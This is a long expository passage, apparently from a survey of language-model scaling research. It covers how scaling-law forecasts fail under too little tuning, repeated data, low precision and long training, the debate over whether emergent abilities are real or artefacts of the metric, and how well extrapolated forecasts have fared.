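Anyone who forecasts from a scaling law assumes that the large run will resemble the small ones in everything except scale. Experimenters can test this assumption by changing one condition, such as the number of passes over the data, and checking whether the law still holds. Because the other conditions stay fixed, the experiment can identify the cause of a failure. It can also show whether a team that trains only small models would have noticed the failure.

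### Too little tuning

In their tuning experiment, Lourie and colleagues fitted each law to transformers with 4 million to 34 million parameters, checked it at 67 million to 134 million, and tested it at 268 million. They compared each law's predictions with the best results from their entire search. Each law's quality depended on how many hyperparameter settings they had tried at each size.

| Settings per size | Result |
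|---|---|
| 4 | No visible law |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate a law reliably |
| 64 | A clear law that extrapolates poorly |
| 256 | An accurate law |

Small models need such a large search because fewer of their settings are good. The shares given earlier were 7.9% at 4 million parameters and 28.1% at 134 million. By a rough calculation, four random settings therefore have a 28% chance of including a good one at the smaller size and a 73% chance at the larger. "Good" here means within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, which is a loose standard because the error of a good law can be less than a twentieth of that.

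Tuning gets easier with scale partly because fewer hyperparameters matter. Lourie and colleagues estimated the effective number of hyperparameters, γ, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which changing the settings noticeably changes the loss. In their largest models, γ fell to about one. When M random settings are tried, the expected gap between the best loss found and the best possible loss shrinks as M^(−2/γ). Trying 256 settings instead of 4 therefore shrinks the gap by a factor of 8 if γ is 4, and by a factor of about 4,000 if γ is 1.

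Other choices affected the accuracy of the law but not whether it appeared. Six ways of counting parameters all gave a reasonable law. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared error on the test model by 98%, but the law was recognizable without it. Earlier researchers had concluded that laws based on models below about 100 million parameters are unreliable. These results suggest that much of the apparent breakdown at small scale comes from an inadequate search.

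A team can detect this failure with little compute by doubling the number of settings it tries and checking whether the best losses still fall. If data grow in proportion to model size, one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million or 65,536 at 4 million. However, the team's own architecture may not become easier to tune at the same rate. Lourie and colleagues found that sensitivity fell only slightly in post-norm transformers.

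### Repeated data

Most scaling laws assume that a model sees each token once. When good text is scarce, developers train on it for several passes, or epochs. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* studied this with more than 400 models of 10 million to 9 billion parameters. A model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a final loss only 0.5% higher than one trained for a single epoch on 178 billion.

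The paper accounted for repetition by replacing D in the five-constant formula with a smaller, effective amount of data. If U is the number of unique tokens and R is the number of passes, this amount is

D′ = U · [1 + 15 · (1 − e^(−(R−1)/15))]

Four passes are then worth 3.7 times the unique data, and 16 passes are worth 10.5 times. The formula caps the value at 16 times, so extra passes eventually stop helping but never do harm. In some real runs, however, extra passes made the model worse. With 44 passes, the loss began to rise midway through training and ended far above the formula's prediction. The paper acknowledged this limit and suggested that suitable regularization could prevent the rise.

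Bryant and Liu list three structural failures of the five-constant formula:

- It has no upper limit. With the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, the data term for a model trained on 1,000 tokens is about 167 nats. A model that gives equal probability to each of 50,257 possible tokens has a loss of only 10.8.
- It cannot represent overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples so closely that it gets worse on new ones. For a fixed amount of data, the formula always predicts that a larger model is better.
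- It does not distinguish unique tokens from repeated ones.

Their replacement is

L = E + (L₀ − E) · h/(1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c·N^γ/U^δ

L₀ is the loss of a model that has learned nothing, and D counts every token seen, including repeats. When h is small, h/(1 + h) is close to h, so the formula behaves like a sum of power laws. When h is large, the loss approaches L₀. The first two terms of h describe too small a model and too little training. The third describes overfitting, which gets worse with more parameters and better with more unique data. With unlimited training, the best model size satisfies

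N^(α+γ) = (α·a / γ·c) · U^δ

and any larger model does worse.

Bryant and Liu tested the formula on published language-model runs and on new experiments with images, physics simulations and short stories. The table gives typical errors in the logarithm of the loss on held-out runs with the most compute. An error of 0.01 is about 1% of the loss.

| Runs | Five-constant formula | Effective-data formula | Bryant and Liu |
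|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.331 | 0.335 | 0.127 |
| Short stories | 0.167 | 0.079 | 0.183 |
| Language models with repeated data | 0.093 | 0.083 | 0.060 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues' runs | 0.023 | 0.019 | 0.008 |

Even the new formula's 6% error on repeated text is far too large for many decisions. The formula predicts the lowest loss reached during training, which a developer could obtain by stopping early, so the overfitting term doesn't depend on the number of passes.

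Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, predict the final loss instead. They trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens, with up to 16 passes. The simplest version of their law keeps the five-constant formula, counts repeated tokens as fresh, and adds a penalty:

P · (R − 1) · N/U

The penalty grows with each extra pass and with the number of parameters per unique token. A version with four fitted constants describes the runs better and implies that each pass adds a larger penalty than the one before. Lovelace and colleagues tested it by training the model that each law predicted would be best with 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations.

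| Law | Parameters | Passes | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-constant formula | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Effective-data formula | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Formula with a penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the best and worst choices differ by 0.14 nats. The winning model was more than twice as large as any in the fit, so this tests extrapolation.

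Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, found almost the same penalty by comparing runs on repeated data with runs that used the same compute on fresh data. For models of 23 million to 361 million parameters, the extra loss was 0.0203 · z^1.07 bits per byte, where z = (R − 1)·N/U.

Whether small runs reveal the harm from repeating data depends on how the experimenter chooses U, the number of unique training tokens. When Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same billion tokens, the best number of passes over the data fell from about 15 at 127 million parameters to about 4 at 2 billion. Models below 60 million parameters showed no clear harm even after 64 passes. A team that tested only these small models on its full dataset would have seen no clear sign of this harm.

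When Chai and Xiong gave every model 2.5 unique tokens per parameter, the best number of passes over web text stayed between 3.7 and 4.4 for models with 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. An experimenter should therefore shrink the dataset along with the model. For example, a 2-billion-parameter model trained for eight passes over 4 billion tokens has a z of 3.5, which implies a penalty of about 0.08 bits per byte. A 100-million-parameter model trained for eight passes over 200 million tokens has the same z and uses 1/400 of the compute.

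The same problem affects the choice of data mixture. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, combined 117 million tokens of Wikipedia text with plentiful web text and looked for the proportions that gave the lowest loss on Wikipedia. A short test run makes fewer passes over the scarce text than the full run will, so the mixture that does best in it contains too much of that text. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, a test at about 1/16 of the full length misestimated the best share of web text by 0.85. When Zhou and colleagues also cut the datasets to 1/16, which restored the full run's number of passes, the error fell to 0.10. At 30 million parameters, however, the same correction increased the error from 0.25 to 0.55.

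A law fitted to small models may also fail for larger ones even when both repeat the data the same number of times. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ranked web text by quality and repeated the best 5% up to 16 times. For each mixture, they kept the number of repeats the same at every model size. A power law in compute fitted to models of 252 million to 1.2 billion parameters still underestimated the loss of larger ones. They concluded that the benefit of repeating text runs out sooner for larger models. Their new law, which accounts for this, predicted the loss of models with up to 7 billion parameters, including on new mixtures, with an average error of 0.15% and a maximum of 0.96%.

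Chai and Xiong found the opposite trend when they held tokens per parameter fixed and repeated part of the data eight times. The repetition harmed the model 33% less at 1.2 billion parameters than at 45 million on web text, and 21% less on code. The experiments differ in ways that may explain the conflict. Liu and colleagues measured loss on five downstream tasks rather than on web text, and their tokens per parameter fell from about 88 at 1.2 billion parameters to about 61 at 7 billion.

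The training recipe also affects how much harm repetition does. Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay, a setting that pulls parameters towards zero, to ten times its usual strength, which reduced the penalty from repetition by about 70%. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) trained networks to predict the forces on atoms, with 100 passes over the data. The power law broke down after a certain number of passes, but training on altered copies of the examples restored it with the same exponent as in single-pass training. This is strong evidence that repetition caused the break. Chai and Xiong changed only the order of the repeats. Repeating each portion of the data many times in a row, instead of once per pass, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte.

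### Low-precision arithmetic

Developers commonly train language models with 16-bit numbers. Using 8 or 4 bits is faster, but it rounds each number more coarsely and usually raises the loss. If the small runs use 16 bits and the large run uses 4, the forecast has to include this increase, and recent studies disagree about how the increase changes with scale.

In *Quartet*, Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025) treat low precision as if it shrank the model and the dataset by fixed factors, so more parameters and tokens can make up for this. They estimate that 4-bit training might have been the best choice for models such as Llama 3.

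*Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty that never shrinks. It shows how such a penalty can arise using a single weight θ and a loss of (θ − ¼)². The computer stores θ precisely but rounds it to a whole number before calculating the loss. The best rounded value is 0, but while θ rounds to 0, each update increases it until it rounds to 1. Updates then decrease it by three times as much per step. The rounded weight therefore spends a quarter of its time at 1, however long training lasts, and the average loss stays ⅛ above the loss at 0.

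Kim and colleagues fitted both laws to published runs of models with 30 million to 100 million parameters and predicted the runs at 200 million. Their own law missed by 0.10% on average and the *Quartet* law by 0.39%. When they held out the longest runs instead, the errors were almost equal, at 0.22% and 0.23%. The evidence for a permanent penalty comes mainly from the forward pass, which computes the model's predictions. Removing the forward penalty from the law tripled its squared error, while removing the backward penalty increased it by 9%.

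*Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025) proposes a penalty proportional to D^β/N^α, which grows with the amount of data. The formula is based on 366 runs of up to 679 million parameters and 100 billion tokens, with checks on models of up to 70 billion parameters. Beyond a critical amount of data, further training raises the loss. For a 1-billion-parameter model, this amount is estimated at 0.4 trillion tokens at 4 bits, 27 trillion at 8 bits and 1,730 trillion at 16 bits. The last two figures are extrapolations far beyond the longest run. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) also found that the 4-bit penalty depends significantly on the number of training tokens.

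These laws lead to different recommendations for real models, including the smallest Llama 3 model. Kim and colleagues assume that 4-bit arithmetic is three times as fast as 16-bit and that 8-bit is 1.8 times as fast. Under that assumption, their law predicts that using 8 bits throughout is best once the budget reaches about 5 × 10^22 operations, and that Llama model used about 7 × 10^23. However, the 5 × 10^22 threshold is about 250 times the budget of their largest run, and the studies used different 4-bit formats.

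Pairs of small runs that differ only in precision could help settle the dispute. If N and D grow together, the gap between the two losses should shrink towards zero under the *Quartet* law and level off above zero under the law of Kim and colleagues. If only D grows, the gap should keep widening under the floating-point law, and this would be visible well before the loss turns upward. The loss turns upward at the critical amount of data, where the penalty from low precision equals the remaining loss from limited data. At a tenth of that amount, with β = 0.37, the penalty is already 18% of the remaining loss from limited data.

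### Small models trained for a long time

According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter, far more than the compute-optimal 20. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) argues that such long training is even more beneficial when a model answers each question several times.

Runs at a single ratio of tokens to parameters don't reliably predict results at other ratios. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) tested this by leaving out the one longer run, an 80-million-parameter model trained on 160 tokens per parameter, and concluded that such runs are essential for fitting its law.

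Evidence is mixed on whether the usual trend continues at very high ratios of training tokens to parameters. Liu and colleagues used constants from much shorter runs to predict the loss of a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on 640 billion tokens, or about 530 per parameter. Bryant and Liu tested formulas on published runs with up to about 640 tokens per parameter. On held-out runs, the five-constant formula was off by about 3.7% and their own formula by 1.4%, but the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

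Liew and Kato (2025), in *Reusing Overtrained Language Models Saturates Scaling*, found signs that improvement slowed when they expanded a trained model from 0.5 billion to 1 billion parameters and continued training it to 200 tokens per parameter. Adding a saturation term to their scaling law halved the squared error for the longest runs. The slowdown may be specific to models built from smaller ones, and a similar experiment with tiny models was too noisy for a firm conclusion.

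Extrapolating from the start of training can also mislead. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* that improvement slows abruptly early in training, so the loss curve looks like two straight lines on a log-log plot. Larger models reach a lower loss before the slowdown and improve faster after it. A forecast based on the first line would be too optimistic, but even a short run can show the slowdown.

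### Listing what will differ in the large run

All these failures have known causes, so a team can anticipate them by listing how the conditions of its small runs will differ from those of the planned one. Suppose it plans to train a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, using 4-bit arithmetic and several passes over scarce text. A model with 100 million parameters, trained on 1/80 of the data, can match the tokens per parameter, the number of passes and the precision with 1/6,400 of the compute. The team would still need to train models of several sizes to see whether the penalties change with scale, and to do a thorough search at each size.

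But the researchers already suspected that the condition they changed mattered, so these experiments don't show how likely a large run is to fail for a reason nobody has thought to test.

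## Emergent abilities and whether a jump in scores is a break

Since 2022, researchers have argued about whether the steep rise in scores that marks an emergent ability reflects a change in the model or only the scoring method. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* still presented the question as contested in 2026.

### Skills that appear only in large models

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. They collected examples from published tests, most of which gave the model a few solved problems in its prompt and then a new one. On a set of simple arithmetic problems, GPT-3's score stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at about 2 × 10^22 operations. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 operations or fewer did no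 better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better.

Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody can predict emergent abilities by extrapolating from the performance of smaller models. One of their cases shows that a failure at small scale can be misleading. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective caused the failure, and suggested changing them. PaLM, a Google model of the same general type, later scored above chance without those changes, using about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

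The scale at which a skill appears also depends on how the model is built and trained. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored near chance. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and architectural differences as possible reasons. A threshold observed in one model family is therefore a poor guide to the threshold in another.

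They also anticipated much of the later criticism. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answer was already falling in small models whose scores were still at chance. They considered this an incomplete explanation because it did not predict the scale at which scores would rise. They and their critics both accept that the loss can fall steadily while the score jumps, but they draw different conclusions from it.

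### How an exact-match score creates a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), attribute most reported jumps to the metric. A loss of L on a token corresponds to a probability of e^−L for the correct token, so the probability of matching every token of a ten-token answer is roughly e^−10L.

The table shows how this affects a smoothly falling loss. It assumes the loss on the answer has no floor and falls as N^−0.35, an exponent close to those fitted for language models.

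| Relative model size | Loss per token | Chance of getting one token right | Expected wrong tokens | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 1.0 | 37% | 6.3 | 0.005% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 61% | 3.9 | 0.7% |
| 4.3 | 0.3 | 74% | 2.6 | 5% |
| 14 | 0.2 | 82% | 1.8 | 14% |
| 99 | 0.1 | 90% | 1.0 | 37% |

As the loss falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the success rate rises from under 1% to 37%, although the loss follows a single power law throughout. A short test makes the jump look even sharper, because a model with a little ability can score zero and look the same as a model with none. On 100 questions, the model with a loss of 0.5 has about an even chance of getting none right, and the smallest model almost certainly gets none right.

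The formula also suggests a way to check for a real break. If S is the success rate and the loss is c·N^−α, then

ln(−ln S) = ln(10c) − α ln N

This is a straight line in ln N. If the line bends, the number of tokens that must match can't be the reason.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having four models from the GPT-3 family multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped at the largest model. When they rescored the same outputs by how many edits each answer needed to be correct, performance improved smoothly. With more test questions, they also measured above-chance accuracy in even the smallest model.

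Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at the emergent abilities that researchers had identified in BIG-Bench. More than 92% appeared under two of its 39 metrics, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. This share depends partly on how often BIG-Bench uses those two metrics, so their second test is more direct. They rescored multiple-choice tasks on which LaMDA, another Google model, had shown a jump. The jumps disappeared under the Brier score, which is based on the probabilities a model gives to the options. Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps in image classifiers by counting a model as successful only if it classified every image in a group correctly.

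These results show that a metric can produce a jump, and that it probably did in several well-known cases. Schaeffer and colleagues state that they are not claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less cautious in an article by Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying that the apparent emergence existed only because of the choice of metric. Quanta Magazine reports that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

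The metric argument also doesn't provide a forecast by itself, because the average loss doesn't determine the score. Suppose each answer is ten tokens long, and the loss per token is 0.1 on half the questions and 0.9 on the other half. The average is 0.5, and the model gets about 18% of the answers exactly right. It would get only 0.7% right if every question had a loss of 0.5. A forecaster needs the loss on each question, or at least the distribution of losses across questions.

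### Thresholds that remain under continuous scores

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) compared benchmark scores with training loss instead of model size. They trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested them on 12 benchmarks throughout training. Models of different sizes scored about the same at the same loss. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2 nats, then began to climb. These four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of math word problems.

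Du and colleagues tested whether the metric caused the threshold by rescoring MMLU and C-Eval with a continuous metric, the probability of the correct option. The threshold remained, and although the Brier score started improving before it, they argue that this was not progress on the task.

A smooth Brier curve can hide a threshold, because the score can improve while accuracy stays at chance. The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the truth (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. On four-option questions, a model that performs at chance scores 0.75 if it gives each option 25%, but averages 1.02 if it puts 70% on an arbitrary option and 10% on each of the others. It can therefore improve from 1.02 to 0.75 just by becoming less confident. This effect may also account for some of the smoothness in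 the LaMDA test.

The MMLU and C-Eval results are strong evidence that metrics don't explain every jump. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) found the same with a different model family on MMLU and CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. The evidence for GSM8K is weaker because Du and colleagues scored it only by exact match, so the ten-token argument could still apply. The value of 2.2 also holds only for their training text and tokenizer.

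A score can jump at a real threshold without the model suddenly acquiring knowledge. On MMLU, part of the jump comes from learning to answer in the multiple-choice format. A smaller model may have learned some of the answers but be unable to give them by picking a letter.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast even when the metric has no threshold. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) measured how closely the result on each question followed training compute, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when they divided the correct answer's probability by the total for the listed options.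 Using the Brier score made little further difference, and using accuracy lowered the correlations again.

The wrong options cause the difficulty. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the best wrong answer 1%, with the rest on text that isn't among the options. A larger model gives them 6% and 10%. The correct answer's probability has tripled, but the model now gets the question wrong. A forecast therefore has to include how the probabilities of the wrong options change. The 2023 paper recommended continuous metrics for forecasting, but the 2024 paper, which all three of its authors also worked on, found that a continuous metric is not enough.

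### Runs that differ only in their seed

Most scaling plots show one training run per model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of small transformers at each size, changing only the random seed. In one task, the models trained on adding numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers.

At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with size, but the most common result jumped. Zhao and colleagues then replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token of the answer. The two clusters remained, so the threshold in the accuracy metric had not created them.

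Averaging scores over training runs can hide a jump in individual runs. Suppose the chance of a successful run is 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95% at five successive sizes, and that successful runs score 90% while the others score zero. The average rises smoothly from 4.5% to 18%, 45%, 72% and 86%, yet no individual model scores 45%. A team that trains one model per size would see a jump, and another team with different seeds might see it at a different size.

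In the addition task, the two clusters appeared abruptly once the models had three layers or two attention heads per layer (attention heads select which earlier tokens to use). Most runs still failed at that point. Zhao and colleagues interpret this threshold as the minimum capacity for the task, which can be much smaller than the size at which a single run is likely to show the skill.

Similar clusters appeared in a language model with half a billion parameters. The researchers randomized its last attention layer and its output layer, then trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, and repeated this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored close to zero on MMLU. At 10% the runs split into two clusters, which were also visible in the loss on MMLU questions, and above 20% every run reached roughly the level of guessing or better. A model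 three times as large reached that level consistently at 10%. The training loss formed a single smooth cluster, so an experimenter who watched only the training loss would have missed the split.

In this experiment the low cluster scored near zero rather than 25% because those models failed to give valid multiple-choice answers. Partly resetting a trained model may also produce different variation from training it anew. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues avoided both limitations in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) by using complete training runs and tasks that were not multiple-choice. They studied Pythia, a family of open language models with many saved checkpoints, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size.

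In one task, the model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. The jump came at a different time for each seed, but earlier on average in larger models. Some of the smaller models never learned the task, but all ten runs at 160 million and at 410 million parameters did. The score was the probability of a single token, so the argument about exact matches doesn't apply.

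Baherwani and colleagues also found a cause inside the models. They copied attention patterns from the checkpoint just after the jump into as many as 16 attention heads of the checkpoint just before it, which recovered most of the improvement. Their main tests used single prompts and simple skills, so they don't establish how often complex abilities arise this way. But the results show that abrupt learning and smooth scaling laws can coexist, as in the solvable model that recovers hidden features one by one.

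### Whether a jump is real and whether it was predictable

*Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) examines what "cannot be predicted" means in the definition by Wei and colleagues, who were referring to extrapolation from the scores of smaller models. In that sense, their claim holds even for the ten-token example, because the two smallest models would score at or near zero on an ordinary test. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo reply that a different measurement would have shown steady improvement, which is compatible with Wei and colleagues' claim.

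A real jump can also be partly predictable. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. The paper presents this as a strong counterargument to the claim that emergence is a mirage, and changing the metric would not help a model with too few layers. But anyone who knows the minimum can predict which models will fail. By contrast, jumps in multiple-choice accuracy may come entirely from the scoring rule and still be hard to forecast, because the probabilities of the wrong options are hard to forecast.

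Neither the jump in score in the ten-token example nor the threshold that Du and colleagues found is a break in the loss. The training loss passes their threshold of 2.2 without changing its trend, but the curve that converts loss into a score changes there. Even a perfect forecast of the loss would therefore not predict the jump, unless an earlier model had already passed the threshold and revealed where it lies. Once researchers know the threshold, they can use the loss law to predict which planned models will cross it. Du and colleagues add that further thresholds at larger scales are not guaranteed.

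For many decisions it doesn't matter whether the metric caused the jump. Snell and colleagues point out that the quantity people care about may itself be discontinuous. An almost correct program may not run at all, so a developer who needs to know when a model will write working programs has to forecast how often its programs will be fully correct.

### How far ahead the methods have worked

| Method | Longest lead in a test | Main blind spot |
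|---|---|---|
| A continuous score | No forecast of a larger model in the 2023 paper | Changes in the wrong options |
| Many samples per question | About 2.6 times the compute | Multiple-choice tests and skills that accelerate |
| Fine-tuning small models | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute, depending on the task | Skills that combine many others |
| Many seeds | No forecast of a larger model | Models below the minimum capacity |
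| A known precursor inside the model | About 1.2 times the training time | Skills whose mechanism nobody knows |

**Many samples.** *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) samples a model's answers to each question until one or two are correct, up to 100,000 attempts. The success rate is the share of attempts that are correct. The smallest model in the ten-token example would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts, so this method could measure its ability. An ordinary test of 100 questions would first show a clear signal at a success rate of around 5%, in a model about 30 times larger.

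Hu, Liu and colleagues trained models of 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters and used them to predict the success rates of a model with 2.4 billion. For one set of programming problems they predicted 5.987%, and the actual rate was 5.990%. Their three other main forecasts were off by 1.7%, 2.9% and 19%, so the first was probably so accurate partly by luck.

They also examined eight tasks in which the model has to pick up an unusual pattern from its prompt. The plot of ln(−ln S) curved downwards on five of them, meaning improvement sped up with scale. The other three lacked measurements for the smallest models. This is evidence of a change that exact matching can't explain, although each task had only 20 questions.

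Hu, Liu and colleagues proved that if a problem needs several reasoning steps, −ln S is a sum of falling power laws, which can only flatten, not steepen, on a log-log plot. If a model instead has several ways to solve a problem and uses the best one, the curve can steepen when a faster-improving method overtakes the others. A formula with two such methods fitted the data better, but the researchers did not look for the methods inside the models or test a forecast.

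**Fine-tuning.** Snell and colleagues gave small models extra training on the task itself. After this fine-tuning, scores rose above chance in weaker models than before, and using more examples shifted the threshold further. They described the score as

score = B + A · max(T(n) − L, 0), with T(n) = k · (log n)^a + c

L is the model's loss before fine-tuning, n is the number of fine-tuning examples, and T is the loss at which the skill appears. They fitted the constants to many values of n, then extrapolated down to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt to get the threshold for a model with no fine-tuning.

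They fitted the formula to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model and compared its predictions with results from models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. On all four benchmarks, the predicted threshold was within 0.1 nats of the actual one. They then removed the later checkpoints to test how far ahead the method could predict. The longest lead at which it still worked was 4.3 times the compute for MMLU, 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA (a test of grammar) and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA. The GSM8K result is less certain because one prediction failed between two that succeeded.

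The criterion of 0.1 nats is also fairly loose. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, lowering a loss near 2.2 by that amount takes roughly five times the compute, which is about the same multiple as the longest lead. This comparison is approximate because the models used different text. Many of the predictions were also much closer than the criterion required.

Snell and colleagues also predicted when models would begin to solve problems in APPS, a difficult programming benchmark. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters solved only 0.16% of them. They predicted that, if Meta had trained a larger model on the same data, the skill would have emerged at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this forecast because Meta did not train such a model.

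Training a small model with many random seeds can reveal a skill that a single run would probably miss. If 5% of small runs learn the skill, 45 runs have a 90% chance of including at least one that does. If each run uses a tenth of the full run's parameters and a tenth of its data, the 45 runs together use 45% of the full run's compute. If only 1% of small runs learn the skill, a 90% chance takes about 230 runs, or 2.3 times the full run's compute. If the model is too small to learn the skill at all, more runs won't help.

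**Internal precursors.** *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) predicted when in training models would learn to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Models learn this skill with the help of an attention head that looks at the previous token, so Howe used the formation of that head as an alarm. In 30 tiny transformers, the skill appeared a median of 975 steps after the alarm. Training loss was equally good at ranking the runs by when the skill appeared, but it gave only about 50 steps of warning. Howe then applied the rule unchanged to 20 new runs with a different model width or artificial language. The skill appeared within the predicted interval in 19 of them.

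Howe also tested for false alarms by training models that could not acquire the skill. The alarm never went off in the first language, but it went off in all ten models trained on a language where looking at the previous token was useful for another reason. The false alarms disappeared when Howe also required an early change in the model's behaviour. Howe could design this test only because researchers already understood how the copying skill works.

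## How extrapolated scaling laws have fared at larger scale

The most direct test of a scaling law is to publish its prediction, train the larger model and compare the result with the prediction. A small error on a long extrapolation is much less impressive if the forecaster could still adjust the method after seeing the result. So far, forecasts of training loss have done well when the large run used the same training recipe as the small ones. Forecasts of task scores have done worse, and there is little public evidence on how well forecasts have done for the largest commercial models.

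### The 2020 rule for model size

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes the division of compute between parameters and data as the core of scaling laws. The law that Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020 got this division badly wrong. In their fit, the best model size grew as C^0.73, where C is compute, so with ten times the compute, the best model would be 5.4 times as large but trained on only 1.9 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and data should each grow by a factor of about 3.2.

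The two rules' recommendations differ more as compute grows. The next table extrapolates the 2020 rule's recommendation at 10^21 operations to Gopher's budget. The last column uses the formula that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted.

| Compute (operations) | Best size, 2020 rule | Best size, later analyses | Extra loss from following the 2020 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 4.7 billion | 2.9 billion | 0.009 nats |
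| 5.76 × 10^23 | 485 billion | 72 billion | 0.039 nats |

At the larger budget, the recommended model size is nearly seven times too large. The extra loss is only 2% of the total, but a well-proportioned run could reach the same loss with less than a third of the compute. Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, fell between the two recommended sizes.

This failure was hard to notice because the rule predicts the best model size, and a single large run can't show whether another size would have done better. A loss that is 2% too high can easily be mistaken for the effect of different text or a different tokenizer. Exposing the mistake required two runs with equal compute but different ratios of parameters to training tokens, such as Gopher and Chinchilla. Many teams could run such a pair at 10^21 operations, but the expected difference in loss at that scale was under 0.01 nats, so they would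 have needed measurements with very little noise to detect it.

Later researchers traced the disagreement mostly to the conditions of the small runs. One cause, described earlier, is that Kaplan and colleagues left embedding parameters out of their counts. In 2024, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result, then brought it into close agreement with Hoffmann's by counting the operations in the model's output layer, shortening the warmup for small models, and tuning the optimizer separately at each scale.

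A detail of the training recipe, such as warmup, can change a fitted exponent. If every run has the same number of warmup steps, warmup takes up a large share of a short run. At a small compute budget, the largest models train for the fewest steps, so warmup hurts them most and the best model size comes out too small. The effect fades at larger budgets, so the fitted line of best model size against compute starts too low and rises too steeply.

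Hoffmann and colleagues had attributed the failure to a different part of the training setup, the learning-rate schedule, but Porian and colleagues got the newer law without careful learning-rate decay. Researchers could measure the failure within two years but took four to identify its causes.

### Losses forecast before the result was known

OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 made predicting a large run's loss widely known. The company fitted a power law with an irreducible loss term to runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. In 2023 it reported that the prediction had closely matched GPT-4's final loss on an internal codebase. According to OpenAI, it made the forecast shortly after training began, without using any partial results from the run. This is one of the longest extrapolations on record. But OpenAI published the forecast together with the outcome and kept the model's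 size and data secret, so outsiders could not check the forecast or find out whether OpenAI had made others.

Marin, an open project that began at Stanford and now belongs to the nonprofit Open Athena, publishes its forecasts before its large runs, which makes them easier to check. Its first family of models for this purpose is Delphi, which also supplied the data for the midtraining page described earlier. Marin Community describes a recipe that converts any compute budget into a complete model configuration, so the large run follows the same rules as the small ones. For example, the recipe multiplies the learning rate by (T₀/T)^0.3, where T is the number of training tokens and T₀ is 2.5 billion. For a run of 600 billion tokens, this correction alone cuts the learning rate to about a fifth.

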